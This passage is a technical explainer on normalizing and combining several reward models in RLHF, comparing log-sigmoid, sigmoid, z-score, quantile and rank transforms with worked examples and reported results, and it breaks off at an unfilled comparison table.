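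$$u(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, f_k(c_k), \qquad c_k = r_k(x,y) - r_k\big(x, y_k^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $f_k$ is the transform for reward $k$, $y_k^{\text{ref}}$ is its reference response and $c_k$ is the centred score.

### The slope sets the weight

If the raw score of reward $k$ rises by a small $\delta$, the combined reward rises by about $w_k\, f_k'(c_k)\,\delta$. The reward's local effective weight, in the exchange-rate sense, is therefore its nominal weight times the slope of its transform at the current score. The two common transforms are the log-sigmoid, $\log\sigma(c)$, with slope $1-\sigma(c)$, and the plain sigmoid, $\sigma(c)$, with slope $\sigma(c)(1-\sigma(c))$.

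| Centred score | Chance of beating the reference | Slope of log-sigmoid | Slope of sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The log-sigmoid gives the most weight to the worst failures, while the plain sigmoid gives them very little. If a response is 2 points above its reference on helpfulness and 2 points below on harmlessness, with equal nominal weights, the log-sigmoid counts a small gain in harmlessness 7.4 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. The plain sigmoid counts the two gains equally. If the response is instead level with its reference on helpfulness and 4 points below on harmlessness, the plain sigmoid gives harmlessness only a fourteenth of the weight of helpfulness.

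These weights depend on how good each response is, whereas GDPO's depend on how much the sampled scores for each prompt vary. Although the weights change, training still maximizes one fixed objective. Neither slope exceeds 1, so the transforms never enlarge a tiny difference in raw scores.

The slope also affects how training divides its effort among prompts. *DecompRL* (2026) considers increasing transformations of the success rate on problems with right-or-wrong answers. These transformations don't change the best policy for a single problem, but if the slope falls as the success rate rises, training puts more effort into hard problems. With a KL penalty, a nonlinear transform of the scores also changes the best policy for a single prompt.

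### Deriving the log-sigmoid

The argument for the log-sigmoid in particular comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(c)$. The aim of training is then to produce what the starting model would produce, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this target is

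$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$$

One could sample from it by drawing responses from the starting model, showing each to a random annotator beside the reference, and keeping those that the annotator prefers. To make the strength adjustable, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues raise the probability to the power $1/\beta$. Training with a KL penalty leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(u/\beta)$, so the two agree when

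$$\exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\beta\big) = P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$u(x,y) = \log P(\text{good} \mid x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The log-sigmoid differs most from the raw score among very good responses. Suppose annotators prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so at $\beta = 1$ training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, in which case the factor of 10 would mostly reward noise.

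### Sums as a logical "and"

With several rewards, the goal becomes a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements on the different qualities are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y_k^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses. One is balanced and beats its reference 90% of the time on each quality. The other is lopsided and beats its reference 45% of the time on the first quality and 99% on the second.

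| Response | Sum of centred raw scores | Probability of being good on both |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 |
| Lopsided | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 |

With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw sum leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged from the starting model, while training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the balanced response by 1.8.

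A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so a response with a 10% chance of being judged harmless can't score above $\log 0.1$, however helpful it is. But the benefit of improving a quality is limited only when that quality is already good. Far below the reference, $\log\sigma(c)$ is almost equal to $c$, so a response that does badly on both qualities gets nearly the plain sum of its centred scores, and a gain in one nearly offsets an equal loss in the other.

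### When judgements are not independent

The independence assumption is that, for a fixed response, annotators who find it helpful are as likely as others to find it harmless. Helpful responses may well tend to be riskier, which is consistent with the assumption. But the assumption could easily fail, for example if some annotators are lenient about everything.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues assume independence without testing it, and their helpfulness and harmlessness labels come from separate datasets. To test it directly, researchers could ask the same annotators to compare a response with both references, then check whether the share who prefer it to both matches the product of the shares who prefer it to each.

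If a response has probabilities $p$ and $q$ of being good on each of the two rewards, its probability of being good on both lies between $\max(0,\,p+q-1)$ and the smaller of $p$ and $q$, however the two are related. In the example, this range is 0.80 to 0.90 for the balanced response and 0.44 to 0.45 for the lopsided one, so the balanced response always has the higher probability.

When two responses have similar products, the one with the lower product may have the higher true probability. A response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 has a product of 0.36, slightly below the 0.38 of a response with 0.4 and 0.95. But if the same annotators like the first response on each quality, its true probability of being liked on both is 0.6, while the second response's can't exceed 0.4.

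Near-duplicate rewards violate the independence assumption. If a helpfulness model and a thoroughness model reflect the same judgement, a response with a 70% chance of passing gets a combined probability of 0.49 instead of 0.70. Squaring the probability is the same as doubling the weight, so the log-sigmoid doesn't prevent double counting.

### Choosing the reference

When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained on harmlessness alone, they used a refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal would be a useless reference for helpfulness because almost any attempt to answer scores higher. For helpfulness, they scored 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of those scores as the reference. To avoid sampling 64 responses for every new prompt, they trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the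 prompt, then computed the percentile from a normal distribution.

If the reference is far too high, every response falls on the straight part of the curve and the transform has no effect. If it is far too low, the slope is close to zero even when responses could still improve a lot. A constant reference of zero can be too high on one prompt and too low on another. In a test on helpfulness, applying the log-sigmoid to uncentred scores did worse than using the raw scores. Centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change the optimal policy.

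When several rewards are combined, their references also affect how much each one counts. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights, because they see no clear interpretation for a weight, and raise the reference of the reward that should count more. Moving a reference from the median to the 75th percentile of normally distributed scores raises it by 0.67 standard deviations. This increases the slope of the transformed reward at a median response from 0.50 to 0.66 if the standard deviation is 1, and to 0.94 if it is 4. Choosing the same percentile for two reward models can therefore give them quite different effective weights.

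### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using two 220-million-parameter reward models trained on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The helpfulness reference was the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores, and the harmlessness reference was the median. A response counted as a win if a much larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

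The transformed sum won more often than the raw weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. The raw sum's results got worse as the policy moved further away, which is a typical sign that the policy was exploiting errors in the reward models. The paper gives these results only as curves, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state. The transformed sum also produced responses with similar scores on the two qualities, while the raw sum often produced responses that scored high on one and low on the other.

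A mismatch of scale probably doesn't explain the gain. The comparison used the best of nine weightings of the raw sum, with helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Z-scoring with fixed statistics only changes the weights, so these nine weightings also covered z-scored sums unless the scales differed by more than a factor of about nine.

A second experiment, without reinforcement learning, sampled up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. The transformed sum again performed best. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues attribute the gains in this test, and in the PPO runs that stayed close to the starting model, to the "and" effect, because the policy had little opportunity to exploit the reward models in either case.

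The study's design favours the transform in two ways. A response wins only if it meets every criterion, which is also the goal of the transformed sum. The larger reward model learned from the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

The KL coefficients also fit this interpretation only loosely. They ranged from 0.014 to 0.11 for the transformed sum, compared with 0.07 to 0.19 for the raw sum with a helpfulness weight of 0.6. Training at $\beta = 1$ would aim for responses that satisfy one random verdict on each quality. At $\beta = 0.014$, the exponent $1/\beta$ is about 70, which corresponds to requiring 70 independent favourable verdicts on each quality.

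### The unit still matters

Subtracting a reference response's score sets a reward's zero point but doesn't change its scale. The sigmoid gives a true probability only if one point of score equals one logit of annotator agreement. Suppose one reward model's scores are four times too large to meet this condition. The table shows the local weight that a calibrated logit gets under the log-sigmoid.

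| Position relative to the reference, in calibrated logits | Correct scale | Scores four times too large |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 3.93 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The inflated reward has five times its proper weight below the reference and about a quarter of its proper weight above it, where it saturates early, so no single nominal weight can correct both errors. Scores that are too small also cause problems. If the first quality's scores in the 0.9/0.9 example were four times too small, the balanced response's advantage would fall from a factor of 1.8 to 1.2.

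Inflated scores are a realistic worry. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure in which a Bradley-Terry model's predicted preference probabilities drift toward 1 during training.

The remedy is to fit a temperature $T$ for each reward model on held-out comparisons, as *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) does, and use $\log\sigma(c/T)$ as the transformed reward. Dividing by the standard deviation would equalize the spreads, but $\sigma$ would no longer give the probability of beating the reference, and the sum of the transformed rewards would no longer represent being "good on all" the properties.

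### The plain sigmoid

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a framework that relates the transforms. It maximizes the expected value of $\Psi(p)$ minus a KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability that annotators prefer the response to a comparison response and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. Setting $\Psi$ to the logit gives ordinary RLHF on raw scores, $\Psi(p) = p$ gives the plain sigmoid of the centred score, and $\Psi(p) = \log p$ gives the log-sigmoid.

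Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue for a bounded $\Psi$. If $\Psi$ is the logit, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. If annotators always prefer one response, its logit is infinite, and no KL penalty, however strong, can keep the other response in the policy. The logarithm is bounded above but falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, while the plain sigmoid is bounded both above and below.

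With weights of 1, a weighted sum of plain sigmoids is the expected number of qualities on which the response beats its reference. This holds even if the judgements are not independent, because expectations add. But a high probability on one quality can offset a low one on another. A response with probabilities of 0.01 for harmlessness and 0.99 for helpfulness gets the same total as one with 0.5 for both, although their chances of beating the reference on both, assuming independence, are about 1% and 25%.

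Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta used the plain sigmoid in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). Their reference is either the recommended or preferred response from existing training data or a response generated with the starting model. They use the transform to make rewards comparable across prompts and to keep one extreme score from dominating an update. The fairness of the comparison across prompts depends on the references, because a mediocre answer scores well against a poor reference.

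Their method sorts prompts into categories, such as general chat and harmful intent, and uses a single reward model for each category instead of adding helpfulness and harmlessness rewards together. Several categories can share the same reward model. A response that fails a check, for example for factual accuracy, gets a reward of 0. Because the sigmoid's output is always positive, a failed response can never outscore one that passes, which could happen with raw scores because they can be negative.

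### Z-scoring, clipping and sigmoids under PPO

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transforms on a single reward. They call the plain sigmoid of the centred score Preference as Reward (PAR), and average it over up to ten reference responses from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_m^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

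They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 then compared answers from before and after this training on AlpacaEval. It also graded answers from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model, no PPO | 50.00% | 899 | 4.6 |
| raw score | 0.10% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
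| z-score, running statistics | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.00% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| min-max scaling to between 0 and 1, running minimum and maximum | 66.98% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.56% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| plain sigmoid (PAR) | 70.81% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

A win rate near zero means training ruined the model. One model trained on raw scores answered a request for presentation slides about chip design with a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms.

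Z-scoring did not help because it is linear, so the highest-scoring nonsense still received the highest reward. Clipping limits the reward, but the limits here followed the running mean and could rise with the scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the raw score reduced the damage.

Min-max scaling is also linear at any given moment, so saturation can't explain its success. The KL penalty is a likelier explanation. If scores range over six standard deviations, min-max scaling makes them six times smaller than z-scoring does, which makes the same penalty six times stronger relative to the reward. The penalty coefficient in these experiments was only 0.005. In another test, Fu and colleagues found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with raw scores.

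The same confound affects the two sigmoids. Below its reference, the log-sigmoid has a slope between 0.5 and 1, while the plain sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so at an equal coefficient the log-sigmoid counters the penalty at least twice as strongly. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained on helpfulness alone, their smallest coefficient for the log-sigmoid was 0.02, four times larger. The gap between 47.56% and 70.81% is therefore not good evidence that the plain sigmoid has the better shape. A fair test would compare the two at the same distance from the starting model.

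Other results do support the sigmoid shape and the centring. During a second pass over the data, the win rate fell with min-max scaling but held steady with PAR. The sigmoid of the uncentred score did much worse than the centred version, and a single reference response worked about as well as ten. Fu and colleagues found that the predicted chance of beating the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that, where the sigmoid flattens.

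### A smaller effect under GRPO

In further experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness data, Fu and colleagues compared PAR only with raw scores. Under PPO, training on raw scores eventually damaged three of four models, while PAR kept them stable. Under GRPO, the differences were smaller. Llama-3.1-8B ended with a win rate of about 62% with PAR and 52% with raw scores, but Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with raw scores, at 84% against 81%. Training on Gemma2-2B was stable with both rewards.

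Fu and colleagues suggest that bounded rewards mainly help PPO's value network, which has difficulty predicting very large rewards. GRPO has no value network. Its division by the group's standard deviation probably matters too, because it undoes most of the bounding. For example, the sigmoid turns centred scores of 3, 4 and 5 into 0.953, 0.982 and 0.993, a range of 0.04. GRPO then stretches these to advantages of −1.36, 0.35 and 1.01, not far from the −1.22, 0 and 1.22 it gives the raw scores.

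These experiments used one reward at a time. They show that bounding can keep a policy from exploiting a reward model, but they don't show how it affects the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. With several rewards, it would matter whether normalization happens before or after adding them. If GRPO normalizes only the total, the differences in slope between the rewards remain. GDPO would normalize each transformed reward separately, which would largely cancel those differences.

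### Geometric means

Some recent systems express logical "and" with a weighted geometric mean, $\prod_k s_k^{w_k}$, where each $s_k$ is a positive score. Its logarithm is $\sum_k w_k \log s_k$, so if each $s_k$ is a sigmoid, the mean ranks responses exactly as a weighted sum of log-sigmoids does. The derivative of that sum with respect to $s_k$ is $w_k/s_k$, which grows as $s_k$ falls.

*C-MORAL* (2026) applies this to language models that redesign molecules to improve several chemical properties at once. With an ordinary average of the rewards, both GRPO and GDPO made the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. A geometric mean avoided this. Passing each property through a sigmoid before combining them raised a score called SOR from 39.7% to 48.9% under GRPO. The experiment does combine several rewards, but measured chemical properties don't have the arbitrary zero point of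 reward model scores.

Scores need careful scaling before they go into a geometric mean. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of recommendations, scales each objective within its group so that the worst candidate gets a small positive floor and the best gets about 1, however close their original scores were. For the question about caramelizing onions, with a floor of 0.01 and a weight of 0.5 on harmlessness, this scaling would cut the reward of the recipe with the lowest harmlessness score by 90%, even though it scored only a few hundredths of a point below the best.

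## Replacing scores by ranks or quantiles

Unlike sigmoids, ranks and quantiles do not depend on a reward model's units, because they use only the order of its scores. The within-group rank of a response is its position among the responses in its group. The quantile transform compares the response with the starting model's responses to the same prompt and returns the share that score no higher:

$$q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\,\big]$$

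A quantile of 0.8 means that the response scores at least as high as 80% of what the starting model would write.

### Estimating a quantile

Before training, the developer samples $n$ responses to each prompt from the starting model and stores their scores. During training, the code scores each new response and counts the stored scores that are no higher:

$$\hat q(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x,y_i') \le r(x,y)\,\big]$$

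The estimate moves in steps of $1/n$, so with a single reference response it can only be 0 or 1. Its standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which for a median response is 0.16 with ten references and 0.05 with 100. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) gives a bound that covers all responses to a prompt at once. With 100 references, there is at least a 95% chance that no estimate is off by more than 0.14.

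Ties matter mainly for 0-or-1 checks. The definition above counts a tie as a full win, while Balashankar and colleagues count it as half. Suppose the starting model earns a 0-or-1 reward at rate $p$. With full wins, a success gets 1 and a failure gets $1-p$, so they differ by $p$. With half wins, they differ by 0.5 whatever $p$ is. If 2% of the starting model's answers cite a source, citing one raises the score by 0.02 with full wins and by 0.5 with half wins, before any weighting.

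### Increasing transforms change nothing

Applying a strictly increasing function $m$ to the scores leaves every rank and quantile unchanged, because $m(r(x,y')) \le m(r(x,y))$ exactly when $r(x,y') \le r(x,y)$. The function can differ from prompt to prompt. Taking $m(r) = a(x)\,r + f(x)$ with $a(x) > 0$ shows that ranks and quantiles don't depend on the arbitrary zero of each prompt or on an unknown unit. They are also unaffected by some distortions that z-scoring can't remove, such as a reward model's exaggeration of large gaps.

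Such distortions occur in practice. When Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness reward model, the relation between score and rank varied considerably between prompts.

The invariance helps with several rewards only if the developer converts each one to ranks or quantiles before adding them. Ranking the weighted sum of the raw scores preserves any imbalance between the rewards in that sum.

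### Equal spreads, unequal slopes

If scores are continuous, 30% of the starting model's responses have a quantile of at most 0.3, 60% have one of at most 0.6, and so on. The quantiles are therefore uniform between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29. This holds for every reward model on every prompt, so the nominal weights apply to rewards that have the same distribution on the starting model's responses, though the rewards can still be correlated.

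Giving scores equal spread on every prompt also brings back the problem in the caramelized onions example, where harmlessness scores differed only by noise. Answer A was one standard deviation more helpful than B, and B was 1.5 standard deviations more harmless. If the scores are normally distributed and the two answers lie symmetrically around the median, A's helpfulness quantile is 0.38 higher than B's, but B's harmlessness quantile is 0.55 higher than A's, so training again favours B. Treating nearly equal scores as ties would help, but the developer would then need a unit for deciding which scores are nearly equal.

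The local effective weight of a raw score is its nominal weight times the slope of the transform, as with the sigmoids. Here the slope is the density of the starting model's scores:

$$\frac{dq}{dr} = p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)$$

The transform stretches differences where reference scores are common and compresses them where they are rare. For normally distributed scores:

| Standard deviations above the mean | Quantile | Slope, relative to the slope at the mean |
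|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

The slopes are the same below the mean as above it. Suppose a response has median helpfulness but lies three standard deviations below the mean on harmlessness. With equal nominal weights, a small gain in helpfulness counts 90 times as much as a gain of the same number of standard deviations in harmlessness. The log-sigmoid instead gives the most weight to the worst failures.

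### A rude answer and a dangerous one

For example, a reward model might score eight answers to one prompt for harmlessness, giving 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 to six unobjectionable answers, 0.5 to a mildly rude one and −6 to a dangerous one.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) turns ranks into evenly spaced advantages, from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses normal scores instead. It ranks responses from worst to best, subtracts 0.5 from each rank, divides by the group size and takes the standard normal quantile of the result. Tied responses each get the average of their values.

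| Answer | Raw score | z-score | Evenly spaced rank | Normal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.1 | 0.54 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| Second best | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 0.89 |
| Worst unobjectionable | 1.6 | 0.35 | −0.86 | −0.49 |
| Mildly rude | 0.5 | −0.08 | −1.43 | −0.89 |
| Dangerous | −6.0 | −2.60 | −2.00 | −1.53 |

With evenly spaced ranks, the dangerous answer is as far below the rude one as the second-best answer is below the best, although the first raw gap is 6.5 points and the second is 0.1. If helpfulness ranks have the same weight, the dangerous answer beats the rude one overall by ranking two places higher on helpfulness. Normal scores spread out the extremes a little, but the dangerous answer would get −1.53 whether its raw score was −6 or −60.

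Quantiles, like ranks, lose the size of the gaps between scores. If 1% of the starting model's answers are rude or worse and 0.1% are dangerous, a rude answer gets a quantile of about 0.01 and a dangerous one gets about 0.001. The better behaved the starting model is, the closer together these quantiles are.

Choi and colleagues consider the loss worthwhile because reward models learn which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. Ranks also limit the damage from a faulty score. In a group of eight, one outlier can reach a z-score of 2.65, but a normal score computed from ranks cannot exceed 1.53. This is a good argument for using ranks for helpfulness, where very high scores often mean that the policy is exploiting the reward model. It is weaker for harmlessness, where much of what a developer wants to know is how bad the worst failures are.

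*GOPO* used one reward model at a time and groups of eight responses. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GPT-5 preferred the rank-trained policy to the GRPO policy in 52% to 61% of comparisons on summarization and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the training step and sampling temperature. The rank-trained policies reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

Some of this gain may come from the larger size of the advantages. In groups of eight, evenly spaced values from −2 to 2 have a mean square of 1.71, compared with 1 for z-scores, so the KL penalty is weaker relative to the reward. Choi and colleagues observe that the policy moves away from the starting model faster with their method. A comparison at equal KL divergence, or with the ranks rescaled to unit variance, would show how much the ranking itself contributes.

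### When the policy outgrows its reference

Quantiles are uniformly distributed only for the starting model's responses. As the policy improves, the quantiles of its responses bunch near 1. The table assumes normally distributed scores whose mean rises while their spread stays the same.

| Rise in the mean score, in standard deviations | Mean quantile | Standard deviation of the quantiles |
|---|---|---|
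| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Quantile scores bunch near 1 as a reward improves, which shifts the balance toward whichever reward has improved least. If helpfulness has risen by two standard deviations and harmlessness has not moved, helpfulness contributes only 17% of the combined variance under equal weights, assuming the two are uncorrelated. A finite reference set makes the bunching worse. With 100 references, a response three standard deviations above the starting model's mean beats all of them 87% of the time, so many good responses tie at exactly 1.

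Sampling new references from the current policy restores the spread to 0.29. It also changes the value of a raw point, as updating the statistics does for z-scores, so the training objective changes too. Within-group ranks are the extreme case, because the reference is the current group at every step. The average rank is then constant, so a developer has to log raw scores to see progress. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* points out that within-group win rates also always add up to the same total, so training can only reward responses for beating one another.

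### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use quantiles for a different purpose. Their method, QRPO, trains a policy by regression on stored responses, without sampling new ones at every step. Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

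If $Z(x)$ were known, the right-hand side would be a target for each response, and training could minimize the squared difference between the two sides. But the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's responses, and rare high scores dominate this average. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take more than $10^{40}$ samples per prompt. Methods such as DPO avoid this estimate by working with pairs of responses, where $Z(x)$ cancels.

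With quantiles as the reward, the average is over a uniform distribution:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

For a given $\beta$, $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every prompt and every reward model with continuous scores. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.77, so training initially makes a response more likely only if it scores higher than 77% of the starting model's responses.

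Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs. They tuned all four with equal budgets on the Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback datasets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and data | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
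| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO averaged 32.7% and the next best method, DPO, 30.2%.

These results provide little evidence about whether precise quantiles help, because QRPO used only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference, the reward records only whether a response matched or beat it. More references helped when the training responses came from the starting model.

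QRPO also uses only one reward. The chat scores came from ArmoRM, the 19-objective model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained, but QRPO used only its combined score. A weighted sum of several quantiles is not uniform, and its distribution depends on how the rewards correlate, so the formula for $Z$ does not apply. Applying the quantile transform to the sum would make it uniform without changing the order of the responses, though Matrenok and colleagues did not try this.

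Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once the policy is far better than its reference, and suggest training in rounds with a new reference each time. They prove that $N$ such rounds lead to the same policy as one round with $\beta/N$. The proof assumes that the reward stays fixed, but the reward changes if each round recomputes the quantiles.

### Calibrating rewards for how people will use the model

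*InfAlign* also starts by converting scores to quantiles, which it calls calibrated rewards. "Calibrated" here does not refer to matching annotators' rates of agreement. Maximizing the expected quantile minus a KL penalty gives the model the highest chance, for a given penalty, of producing a response that the reward model scores above one from the starting model.

Balashankar and colleagues then transform the quantiles to suit how people will use the model. If a developer plans to sample four responses and keep the best, the reward $e^{10q}$ puts most of the weight on the top of the range. If an attacker may sample repeatedly until one answer is harmful, the reward $-e^{-10q}$ protects against the worst case. Its slope is 10 at a quantile of 0 and 0.07 at the median, so it restores some of the penalty that plain quantiles lose for rare, very bad responses. With 100 references, however, every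 response worse than all of them still gets the same reward.

With PPO and 100 references per prompt, this approach raised best-of-four win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization over the best competing method. On harmlessness, it raised worst-case win rates by up to 5%. A larger reward model, trained on the same kind of comparisons, judged the responses. Each policy had a single objective, so the study doesn't show the effect of adding helpfulness and harmlessness quantiles together.

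### Little evidence on adding them

No published RLHF experiment on text seems to sum plain ranks or quantiles from several reward models. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) does something similar for image generation. It replaces each reward with an average win rate against other samples from the starting model, partly because a bounded range makes several rewards easier to balance.

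The closest test on language models comes from Bai and colleagues, whose method RDPO normalizes each reward before decorrelating. Its normalization is a compromise between ranks and raw scores. It sorts the rewards in a group and replaces each gap between neighbours with

$$\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{gap}}{b\,s}\right)$$

where $s$ is the interquartile range of the reward over the batch and $b$ sets the strength of the compression. It then spaces the responses between 0 and 1 in proportion to these compressed gaps and converts the positions to normal scores. In the example with eight answers, if $b\,s$ is one point, the gap between the dangerous answer and the rude one takes up 62% of the range, compared with 80% for raw scores and 14% for ranks.

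On a small model trained with two or three rewards per task, Bai and colleagues compared this normalization with GDPO's z-scores, using no decorrelation in either case. It scored higher on six of seven benchmarks, including IFEval (81.7 versus 78.6) and Arena-Hard creative writing (27.5 versus 24.0), but lower on Arena-Hard's hard prompts (12.3 versus 14.0). This supports limiting the influence of outliers when adding rewards, but it isn't evidence for discarding the size of the gaps between scores, because the method deliberately keeps part of that information.

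### Adding ranks is a Borda count

Social choice theory has studied sums of ranks since the 18th century. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below it. Adding within-group ranks is a Borda count in which the reward models are the voters, the responses are the candidates, and each model's nominal weight is its number of votes. Adding quantiles is the equivalent for a large number of candidates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines a response's Borda score as its probability of beating a randomly drawn response. For a single reward model, this probability is the response's quantile.

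The best-known weakness of the Borda count is that a losing candidate can change the winner. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.4 and harmlessness 0.6. Answer A is more helpful than B, and B is more harmless than A. With only these two in the group, A gets 0.4 points and B gets 0.6, so B wins. If the policy also samples answer C, which lies between them on helpfulness and is the least harmless of the three, A gets 1.4 points, B gets 1.2 and C gets 0.4, so A wins.

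| Answer | Answers below it on helpfulness | Answers below it on harmlessness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

A now wins, although A, B, the reward models and the weights are unchanged. C scored between A and B on helpfulness, which widened the gap between their helpfulness ranks. With a weighted sum of raw scores, adding C could not affect which of A and B scores higher. GDPO has a milder form of this problem, because adding a response changes each reward's standard deviation.

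With a stored reference set, a response's quantile doesn't depend on what else the policy samples. But it still depends on the choice of references, because the gap between two responses' quantiles is the share of reference responses that score between them. If the starting model often writes answers like C, which scores between A and B on helpfulness, A's lead over B will be large.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions another objection, that a Borda count can fail to choose a candidate that beats every other one head to head. With two reward models, this is an advantage, because head-to-head voting would let the reward with the larger weight decide every comparison on its own. If a reward with weight 0.6 ranks three answers A, B, C and a reward with weight 0.4 ranks them B, C, A, the Borda count gives A 1.2 points and B 1.4, so it picks B, which does reasonably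 well on both.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when annotators disagree, Bradley-Terry training on all pairs of responses orders the responses by their Borda count among the annotators. A response that most people find acceptable can therefore outrank one that a majority prefers but others strongly dislike. Adding the ranks from several reward models repeats the Borda count with the models as voters, so a harm that only a few annotators noticed can lose weight in training and again when the ranks are added.

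## Choosing the weights and checking the combined reward

The normalization methods can give different results even for a single group of four responses. Suppose the responses to a prompt have the scores below, and both rewards have a weight of 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Sum of z-scores | Sum of ranks | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
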